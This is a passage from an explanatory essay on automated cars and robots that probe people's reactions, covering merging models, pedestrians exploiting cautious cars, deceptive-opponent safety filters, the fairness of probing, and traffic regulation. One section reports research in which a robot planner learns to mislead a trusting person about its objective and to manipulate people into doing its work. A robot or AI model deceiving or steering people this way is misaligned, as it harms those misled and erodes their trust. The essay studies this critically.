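T is the probability that the robot's action u turns a person of type θ into type θ′, and the sum runs over the types the person might have been before the action. With T included, if the driver slows for each of three nudges, the belief rises to 0.64, 0.70 and then 0.72. The belief can never pass 0.73, because each nudge undoes part of what it reveals. Merging needs a belief of at least 0.71, so the car does better not to start nudging, since it would spend 1.5 seconds on three nudges for a merge worth 0.1 seconds.

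Hu and Fisac's planner allows the hidden state to drift over time. To avoid provoking people, a planner would also need to model how its own movements affect that drift. These effects can be helpful too, as when a distracted driver looks up from a phone because a car is edging in.

Nobody seems to have measured T for a probe. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) suggests that drivers stuck behind an overly cautious automated car might become aggressive, which would also make waiting risky, but this is only an example, without data. In Scarì and colleagues' merging study, the five people who took the initiative against the automated car may already have been assertive.

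### Learning what the car will do

Drivers can stay calm and still change their behavior over repeated encounters with an automated car. In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) had people play 20 rounds of an online game in which their car and an automated one approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends. Participants earned 13 cents a round, minus a cent for every two seconds they took. The car that started nearer the bridge had the right of way.

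For 18 of the participants, the automated car always backed off the bridge to avoid a collision. Sixteen of them took advantage of this at least once when the automated car had the right of way, and all 16 did it again. Only 32% of this group described their own driving as fair.

Another 37 participants met a car that retaliated in the next round. Its policy came from an optimisation:

π* = the policy that earns the car the most, provided that the person, responding as well as possible, earns at most θ

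Cooper and colleagues set θ to 2 cents. The car then drove onto the bridge and blocked it for 18 seconds, and it returned to normal driving once the person respected the right of way. Of the 31 people who bullied this car, 14 never did so again (p = 0.0016 for the comparison with the first group). The car also honked when people bullied it and throughout the punishment rounds, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the delay from that of the horn. One participant wrote that the car had at first made them "more aggressive", because barging through was easy, until they lost what they had gained in the next round.

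This kind of punishment works only if the car meets the same person again and recognises them. Drivers have the advantage on the road. The cars in a fleet run the same software, so what a driver learns from one applies to the others, but a car usually cannot tell what the driver beside it has learned.

A robot that does work repeatedly with one person can try to learn how that person adapts. Parekh and Losey (2022), in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, give the person a strategy z that stays fixed during one meeting and changes before the next:

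z_{i+1} = f(z_i, τ_i)

Here τ_i is the robot's experience of meeting i, including its own actions, and f is the person's rule for adapting. In one example, a robot arm earns a reward for building the same tower of coloured blocks as the person beside it. A competitive partner avoids the colour the robot chose last time, a collaborative partner copies it, and an indifferent partner ignores it. The robot can't observe z or f, so it learns a compact representation of both from its own states, actions and rewards. It then chooses actions that steer the partner towards strategies that suit the robot, such as picking blocks within the robot's reach.

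Parekh and Losey report that their method earned higher rewards than earlier methods in two user studies, a virtual game of tag and 30 rounds of tower-building. The earlier methods assumed that everyone reacts to a given robot choice in the same way. In the merging example, one possible f is "hold speed if the car backed off last time", so each time the car backs off, it spoils its next test. The method would not help with the annoyed driver, who changes in the middle of a meeting. Parekh and Losey also prove a lower limit on the expected reward with new partners, but it applies only if they come from the same population as earlier partners, and that population changes if people tell one another how to beat the robot.

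### Pedestrians and cautious cars

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, predicted that whole cities would learn this lesson. Stepping out in front of a car resembles the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. In a simplified version, a pedestrian who wants to go first should step out if

seconds saved > q · C

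where q is the probability that the car fails to stop and C is the harm of being hit, measured in seconds. Take C as a million seconds. If a human driver fails to stop one time in 10,000, stepping out carries an expected loss of 100 seconds, far too much for a pedestrian who would save five. If an automated car fails one time in 10 million, the expected loss is a tenth of a second. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*, Millard-Ball's reasoning is that pedestrians know an automated car won't be drunk or distracted and will follow the law. He expected pedestrians to cross with impunity, which could make neighbourhoods friendlier to people on foot, but could also slow the adoption of cars that lose every such contest. He admitted that he had not tested the theory himself, because he always noticed the cars a bit too late to step in front of one.

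Some people do behave as he predicted. *Video observation of encounters between the automated shuttles* analysed 220 hours of video from one location in Oslo and found road users misusing the shuttles' defensive style, though it identified only 83 encounters of any kind. In the experiment described in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, people crossed improperly more often in front of automated vehicles when these posed less risk than human drivers, and some said they crossed "without hesitation". An Austin driver in InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. Others want to obstruct the car. SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* describes a man who punched the windows of a Waymo for six minutes in January 2026 with three passengers inside. The car drove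 off only once he stepped far enough away.

However, the cars do not always give way. In late 2024, more than a dozen Waymos drove past the columnist Geoffrey Fowler at a marked crosswalk, and Waymo has since made its cars more assertive. SFist still found them very cautious near crosswalks in 2026. Together, these reports suggest that a pedestrian can rely on a stationary Waymo to stay put, but not on a moving one to stop. They show that some people exploit cautious cars, but none of them followed the same people for months, so they don't show whether the habit is spreading.

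Companies can respond by building cars that don't always yield. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested one with 27 people, who each crossed its path 20 times. Every half second, if a collision was possible, the vehicle chose between full and half speed at random, with probabilities from a game-theoretic model. In this model, each side becomes more likely to give way as the two get closer, but neither is ever certain to do so. That small remaining chance is what deters the pedestrian. For a single decision, the pedestrian does better to give way when

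q > T / U

where q is now the probability that the vehicle keeps going, T is the delay from giving way and U is the penalty if neither does, both in seconds. With a delay of 2 seconds and a penalty of 100, the vehicle has to keep going only 2% of the time. With a penalty of 3, it has to do so 67% of the time.

Soni and Fox set the vehicle's own collision penalty at 100 seconds, but a penalty of 3 seconds best fitted the pedestrians' behaviour. The participants had little to fear, because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, a person on board could cut the power, and the rules made participants walk in tiny steps. The 3 seconds may also partly reflect discomfort at being close to the vehicle rather than fear of a collision. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested situations, but this is weak evidence about behaviour on streets, because the experimenter moved the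 vehicle's starting point nearer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss.

The person on board had to make three emergency stops. All three participants later said they had been deliberately testing whether this person would intervene, and would have been less aggressive without the safeguard.

### A reaction that anyone can fake

The merging car has such a part too, since it moves back whenever the driver holds speed. Suppose yielding drivers learn this. They would still make room if the car actually merged, but they now often hold speed briefly to make it move back. They slow with probability 0.2, the same as non-yielding drivers, so the nudge no longer gives any information about the driver's type.

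The car's model has not changed. When a driver slows, which happens 20% of the time, the car still raises its belief in "yielding" to 0.8 and merges, expecting to gain 1.2 seconds. The correct belief is still 0.5, so merging is worth

0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 10 = −3 seconds

After the drivers adapted, the car loses an average of 0.6 seconds per encounter plus half a second for the nudge, or 1.1 seconds in total. Before they adapted, each nudge saved a net 0.1 seconds, so one encounter after the change cancels the savings from 11 before it.

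The drivers' rewards explain why the reaction stopped being informative. In the noisily rational model, a yielding driver originally gained 1.4 units by slowing for a nudge, and a non-yielding driver lost 1.4. If getting rid of the car is worth 2.8 units to a yielding driver, slowing now loses that driver 1.4 as well, and the two types behave alike. This assumes that the non-yielding drivers, who were already holding speed, have nothing new to learn. A response can inform the car only if faking it is worse for one type than for the other, and the faker must lose more than it gains. Slowing down meets this condition fairly well, because a driver who wants to keep the car out gives up room by slowing. Holding speed used to meet it, because yielding drivers disliked staying level with a car that was coming over. Once they know that the car will leave, they have little reason to mind.

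The car could make bluffing less rewarding by retreating less often. If it moved back only half the time, holding speed would be worth an extra 1.4 units instead of 2.8, and yielding drivers would slow half the time. A driver who slowed would then be the yielding type with probability 0.71, which is exactly where merging breaks even. To learn anything useful, the car would have to stay half over the line more than half the time when a driver holds speed, even beside drivers who will never give way or haven't seen it.

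Developers could notice the change in their records, because the model predicts that 50% of drivers will slow and only 20% now do. But the same drop would occur if every driver were the non-yielding type, in which case merging after a driver slowed would lose 10 seconds instead of 3. As with startled drivers, the developers would have to check how many of those who slowed later made room. If the car then relearned the probabilities, it would stop nudging and wait, which is no worse than if it could never probe.

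### Planning against a deceptive opponent

The yielding drivers in that example only want to keep their place. An opponent who wanted a collision could slow to invite the car in and then speed up. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Deception Game*, compute which situations are safe against someone who may mislead the robot on purpose. An ordinary safety filter considers positions and speeds. Theirs adds the robot's belief b to the physical state x, and works with the combined state z = (x, b). Leaving out noise and disturbances, the value of a situation is

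V(z) = min{ g(z), max[ ℓ(z), max over u of min over a of V(z′) ] }

The margin g is negative if the robot has already failed, for instance by colliding, and ℓ is zero or more once it has reached its target. The robot picks u to maximize V, the opponent picks a to minimize it, and z′ is the resulting situation, including the robot's updated belief. If V is zero or more, the robot has a way to reach the target without failing. Because the opponent can gain by hiding its type and the robot by forcing it to reveal that type, the safety calculation itself can lead the robot to probe.

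If the opponent could do anything at any moment, the robot would have to be as cautious as if it had learned nothing. Hu and colleagues limit the opponent with an assumption that they call the inference hypothesis:

the opponent's next action must be possible for at least one type θ with b(θ) ≥ ε

The robot ignores types whose probability is below the threshold ε but guards against them again if their probability recovers, and its calculation accounts for this. With ε = 0, it always guards against every type. With ε = 0.2, the merging car would still guard against a non-yielding driver after the other driver slows once, when that type's probability is exactly 0.2, but not after the driver slows twice, when it is 0.06. If yielding drivers have learned to bluff, the true probability is still 0.5. The robot's choice of which types to guard against therefore depends on the same driver model that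 the bluffing has made wrong.

Hu and colleagues simulated a car meeting a person crossing the road, who is either a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8, but only in one direction. They compared their policy with three others. The optimistic policy assumes the person is the most likely type, the contingency policy discards types below the threshold without planning for their return, and the robust policy guards against both types throughout. Each figure comes from 1,000 trials with ε = 0.2. In the last two columns, the opponent violated the hypothesis by acting like types with a probability as low as 0.05.

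| Policy | Failures (%) | Average time (seconds) | Failures, hypothesis broken (%) | Average time, hypothesis broken (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 11 | 4.49 | 16.4 | 4.54 |
| Contingency | 3.1 | 5.20 | 3.7 | 5.13 |
| Robust | 0 | 6.27 | 0 | 6.26 |
| Deception Game | 0 | 4.73 | 3.3 | 4.81 |

When the hypothesis held, their policy was as safe as the robust one and about a second and a half faster. When it did not hold, their policy failed about as often as the contingency policy (33 times against 37), and its speed advantage shrank to a third of a second.

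These results come from a simplified five-dimensional problem, small enough to solve numerically to high accuracy. When Hu and colleagues added nine possible destinations and more realistic movement, they had to approximate the solution with reinforcement learning, which removes the guarantee. Against an opponent trained to deceive within the hypothesis, their policy failed in 5.7% of trials and the contingency policy in 31.2%. The robust policy failed in 22.3%, although its exact version had never failed, which suggests how much performance the approximation can lose. When the opponent could break the hypothesis, their policy failed in 36.4% of trials. The robust policy failed in only 8.1%, but it collided or ran out of time in 84.4%. With an ordinary noisily rational person, their policy failed in 0.5%.

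In one trial, the opponent switched between pedestrian-like and Segway-like movements for 4.4 seconds to hide its type. The car then turned left, and the opponent responded by moving in a direction that a Segway rider in this model can't go. The car identified it as a pedestrian, turned right and passed in front. Hu and colleagues also tried their method with a neural network that forecasts traffic. In the single intersection scenario they tested, small departures from a predicted movement could shift the forecasts greatly. An adversary could therefore change a robot's prediction without moving very unusually. All the opponents were simulated, so the failure rates do not estimate how often real drivers would fool a car.

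### People with good reason to hide their goals

Someone may want to keep a robot uncertain without wishing it harm. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a commander concealing the purpose of troop movements. In a home, a person might not want a robot to work out what condition their medicine treats. The paper distinguishes hiding the truth from showing something false, and deals with hiding.

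Its method reverses the aim of the information-gathering planner. The agent imagines an observer who judges each possible goal by how well the agent's movements fit it. The agent considers only actions that make progress towards its real goal and chooses the one that leaves the observer most uncertain about that goal, as measured by entropy. The printed formula has the wrong sign and would make the agent as easy to read as possible. A driver in Paris with three possible destinations would take a road that leads roughly towards all of them. As each false goal becomes implausible, the agent drops it from the calculation.

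In a test, 69 people who knew they might be deceived were worse at identifying the destinations of agents that hid their goals than those of honest agents. The real goal still became clearer as the agents moved. A second method of hiding goals, which mixed in irrational moves, fooled people more but earned the agent less reward. Because software hid the goals and people guessed them, the study doesn't show how well a person could hide a goal from a robot.

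A cook who wanted to hide whether they were making salad or stew would stick to the steps the two dishes share for as long as possible. Ghose and colleagues' robot fetches the shared ingredients so that the cook runs out of such steps. A robot that seeks information would also probe this cook more persistently than others, because each ambiguous move leaves it unsure of the dish and keeps the expected gain from another probe high.

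## Who bears the cost of being tested

When the merging car nudges, its passengers benefit from the information, but the driver in the next lane may have to brake. In the example so far, the information saves the car 0.6 seconds and the nudge delays it by 0.5, so a loss of more than 0.1 seconds to other drivers would outweigh the gain. Suppose a quicker nudge reveals just as much and delays the car by only 0.2 seconds, for a net gain of 0.4. Half of all drivers slow after a nudge. If each of them loses a second, the average driver loses 0.5 seconds, and the two cars together are 0.1 seconds worse off on average.

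That total treats the driver's time as equal to the car's. With a weight w on the driver's loss, the nudge is worth

0.6 − 0.2 − 0.5w

This is positive if w is below 0.8, so whether the car should nudge depends on how much a stranger's time counts, and measuring the driver can't determine that.

The average also hides that some drivers lose more time than others. Yielding drivers slow 80% of the time and lose an average of 0.8 seconds per nudge, four times the 0.2 seconds the other type loses.

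### Ways to count other people's losses

*Planning with a weight.* *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018) describes a planner that adds the human driver's inconvenience to the car's own cost:

cost = C_self + λ_c · C_court

C_self covers the car's safety and efficiency, C_court is the loss the car causes the driver, and λ_c is the weight between them. The researchers start from the observation that people weight losses more heavily than gains. If a driver felt a lost half-second as a full second, the nudge would stop being worthwhile at a weight of 0.4 instead of 0.8.

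They suggest that designers either learn λ_c from recorded human driving, which makes the car about as courteous as the people in the recordings, or set it higher, particularly for a car with no passengers. The courtesy term also needs a baseline. A driver who gets nudged loses half a second compared with what would have happened if the car had stayed in its lane, but may be better off than if it had cut in without warning.

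The car tests a narrower range of drivers if it fully counts their loss from the nudge. If it ignores that loss, a nudge is worthwhile when the car's belief that the driver is "yielding" is between 0.42 and 0.89. If it includes the loss, the range is 0.52 to 0.81. Neither range includes what the driver loses in the merge itself. Drivers who look pushy fall below both ranges, so the car tests only those who look fairly accommodating.

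*Capping the braking.* A planner can instead reject any movement that would make someone brake too hard. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, contains such a cap for cars turning into a road. Traffic with priority "should not have to decelerate". If it does, the car must leave enough time for a driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes at no more than 3 m/s². For a driver closing on the car at a relative speed of Δv, those two figures imply

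time to collision ≥ 1.5 + Δv / (2 × 3)

At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the driver needs 2.5 seconds, or a gap of 15 metres. Manufacturers can use other figures if they document them and show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk. For lane changes, the Commission refers to a separate UN regulation on automated lane keeping.

A cap of this kind would stop a violent cut-in but hardly affect a mild probe. In the one-dimensional example, a full-metre nudge made a yielding driver slow by 2 m/s, which takes only two-thirds of a second at maximum braking. The cap also applies to each encounter separately, so it doesn't limit how often the same driver has to slow down.

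A limit on the number of probes or questions keeps a robot from repeating them too often. Suppose a kitchen robot has ten chances to question a cook during a meal. The answers would save 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 seconds of work, and each question takes 2 seconds of the cook's time. A robot that asks whenever the answer saves more time than the question takes would ask eight questions. With a limit of three, it should ask only those that save 8, 9 and 10 seconds, as though each question took at least 7 seconds. To do that, it has to predict which questions will come up later.

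Budgets are harder to apply to traffic. If each car could nudge a given driver only once, a commuter who met ten cars from the same fleet on the way to work could still get ten nudges. The limit would have to cover the whole fleet, and the cars would have to recognise other people's vehicles, which raises privacy problems.

The company that writes the planner usually chooses these numbers, as Waymo did when it made its robotaxis more assertive. The company's passengers pay for the ride and the other drivers don't, so it has a commercial reason to put a low weight on the other drivers' time. Regulators can set limits on braking and distance because they can check both from outside the car, but checking a weight inside a planner would be much harder.

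### Is it fair to probe people?

The main argument for probing is that human drivers do it constantly and nobody regards it as an experiment. A model in which drivers test one another fitted Li and colleagues' recorded lane changes better than one without communication. A car that never tested a gap could also hold up everyone behind it. If two cars were waiting behind the merging car and each gained as much from its nudge as it did, the three would save 1.2 seconds in total, more than twice what the braking driver loses. But three cars following closely behind the braking driver might each lose half a second too, bringing the total loss to 2 seconds.

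Comparing robot cars with an individual driver is a weaker defense of probing when a whole fleet is probing. Suppose 3,000 cars each make 20 of the quicker nudges a day. Together they save their own side 6.7 hours a day and take 8.3 hours from other people. The same number of human drivers with the same habits would do as much harm, but one company decides for the whole fleet and can make every car pushier overnight with a software update. It can make them all more polite just as quickly, so the fleet's scale is as much a reason to regulate how pushy the cars can be as to forbid probing.

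The drivers being tested have not agreed to it either. A cook can accept or refuse, before it arrives, a robot that runs small tests. The driver in the next lane can't, because asking would take longer than the merge. Arguably, anyone who uses a public road accepts that other people will merge, hesitate and change their minds. This argument is convincing for a car that needs the gap, but not for one that collects data for its maker by nudging drivers it has no need to pass.

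Averages may understate the burden on slow or anxious people. A startled driver may brake much harder than a confident one, and a robot car is likely to interpret the braking as willingness to yield. Designers could give extra weight to the burden on such drivers, but the car would first have to identify them, possibly by probing them. A low limit on how sharply the car may nudge anyone avoids the need to identify them, but the car then learns less from everyone.

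### Where learning turns into steering

The more serious objection is that a robot which plans around people's reactions may end up manipulating them. Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, studied this with a person who does not know the robot's objective and has to infer it from what the robot does. In their example, the two are setting a table over two turns. Each can carry up to two plates per turn, but they can't both carry at once. Each scores

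(plates on the table at the end) − θ · (sum of the squares of the number carried each turn)

where θ measures how much that party dislikes carrying. The robot's θ is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25, so both find carrying fairly easy, and each would rather the other did it.

In this model, a trusting person assumes that the robot acts as if everyone already knew its objective. Such a robot would bring a single plate only if θ were at least 1/3, so when the robot brings one plate, the trusting person concludes that carrying is hard for it and brings two more. A rational person knows that the robot may be choosing its actions to create an impression. The figures below are for a person who already had good reason to think θ was low.

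| The person | Robot carries | Person carries | Robot's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 2, then 2 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting | 1, then 0 | 0, then 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

The robot gains 0.4 by misleading the trusting person, who loses 2, and the table ends up a plate short. Misleading the person is the robot's best move once its plan includes the person's belief about it, even though nobody programmed it to deceive. Being rational doesn't always protect people. A rational person who has little idea of the robot's θ beforehand also ends up carrying two plates and scoring 2.

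Sometimes the person benefits from being steered. Losey and Sadigh simulated a robot and a person pushing a table towards a goal, and gave the robot a higher priority on saving effort than the person first believed. The robot began by pulling the table the wrong way. The person concluded that saving effort was a high priority for the robot and took over, and both ended up better off. The pull therefore at least partly corrected a mistaken belief, whereas the single plate created one.

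Ten volunteers also used a keyboard to balance a pendulum on a screen alongside a virtual robot. One version of the robot always helped, while the other pushed the pendulum off balance at the start so that the person would take over. People did more of the work with the second version (p < 0.001), and the pendulum stayed upright for less time (p < 0.05). Both robots had the goal of keeping the pendulum upright, but when people rated whether that was the robot's goal on a 7-point scale, they gave the helpful robot 5.60 and the other 3.45. They reported understanding the two about equally well, at 5.45 and 5.05. People who have been misled may not know it, so a lack of complaints is poor evidence that a robot isn't manipulating anyone.

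Losey and Sadigh see a use for this in assistive and rehabilitation robots, which often help too much. A robot that gets a patient to do more of the work may be doing what the patient came for. The patient could agree to that approach in general terms beforehand without knowing which movements were tricks.

One way to tell a probe from manipulation is to ask whether it would still work if the person knew its purpose. In the earlier example, explaining the nudge cut the information it gave the car from 0.278 bits to about 0.15. The single plate, however, achieves nothing once the person knows that the robot could easily have carried two. By this test, the merging car's nudge is mostly a probe but partly steering, because some of the driver's reaction comes from believing that the car is more committed than it is. A planner that rewards the car for the driver's slowing, as well as for learning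 the driver's type, moves further towards steering even if the car's movement looks the same.

### What the rules require

Traffic law limits how far one driver may impose on another. Under the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, giving way means not continuing a manoeuvre that might compel other drivers to change speed or direction abruptly. Britain's Highway Code is stricter about lane changes and tells drivers to make sure they won't force anyone to change course or speed at all. A robot car's gentle nudge to test another driver would probably meet the first standard. Whether it meets the second depends largely on whether a driver who chose to slow down counts as having been forced to.

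These rules apply to automated cars in the EU because the European Commission requires the cars to obey the traffic rules of the country they are in. The cars must also adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by not disrupting its flow, and signal their intended manoeuvres. A probing car would have to signal a lane change that it hasn't decided to make, and the signal might itself change what the driver does. The cars must also record each lane change they abort. If a nudge and retreat counted as an aborted lane change, inspectors could find out how often a fleet was testing people. These requirements date from 2022. They already covered automated valet parking, and in March 2026 the Commission added the technical requirements and validation processes needed to approve it for the mass market, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for automated valet parking* (2026).

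In June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) described as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. One of them is a draft UN Regulation, provisionally No. 185, that countries can apply when approving vehicles. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. As of October 2026, it is not yet in force.

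The companion text, a Global Technical Regulation, gives little basis for deciding whether a particular nudge is acceptable. The January draft requires a system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the draft has no quantitative performance requirements. Manufacturers instead have to build a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Since competent and careful people do test gaps, a manufacturer could argue that its cars should too.

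Of these texts, the draft UN Regulation comes closest to addressing probing, in its provision on unreasonable disruption to traffic. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the UK proposed in April 2026 to reword the guidance on this provision to make clear that normal interaction may require other people to adjust their speed. Its examples were using on-ramps, slowing for traffic lights and waiting at unprotected turns. A car that nudges while joining from an on-ramp seems to fit these examples, but one that brakes on an open road to see whether the driver behind is paying attention does not obviously fit any of them. The guidance was still a draft in the spring and creates no new obligations.

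Each country also decides how to use the global text. China's representative told the UN working group that its national regulation would be based on the draft but more detailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked for public comments in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thought the US would almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules, and noted in March that the US had no comparable federal regulation.

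Outside traffic, the most relevant project is a standard on "nudging" by robots, meaning influencing people's choices. The engineering association IEEE approved work on the standard, P7008, in June 2017, and the authorisation was originally due to expire at the end of 2021, according to IEEE. More than nine years after approval, IEEE's *Draft Standard for Ethically Driven Nudging for Robotic, Intelligent and Autonomous Systems* is still a draft. It covers systems that "adaptively influence behavior by subtle means" and would require organisations to produce evidence of the steps they had taken to prevent harm. The IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's call for contributors, *Wanted*, mentions systems that learn from how well their nudges work and sets the goal of "informed, non-coerced choice".

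That description would cover a robot that steers a patient or a cook. Whether it covers the merging car is less clear. An earlier IEEE summary defined nudges as overt or hidden suggestions or manipulations meant to influence "a user", and the driver in the next lane isn't using the car. The planner may also be designed only to learn about the driver, even though the car's movement influences them.

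Research ethics rules also fit these robots poorly. The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with human subjects, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. A car that nudges one driver so it can decide whether to merge is not doing research in this sense. A company that randomly varied how hard its cars nudged, in order to publish a better model of drivers, would be much closer to it. But the rule mainly binds federally supported research, so a company paying for its own road tests could fall outside it. Where the rule does apply, an ethics board can waive consent if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver.
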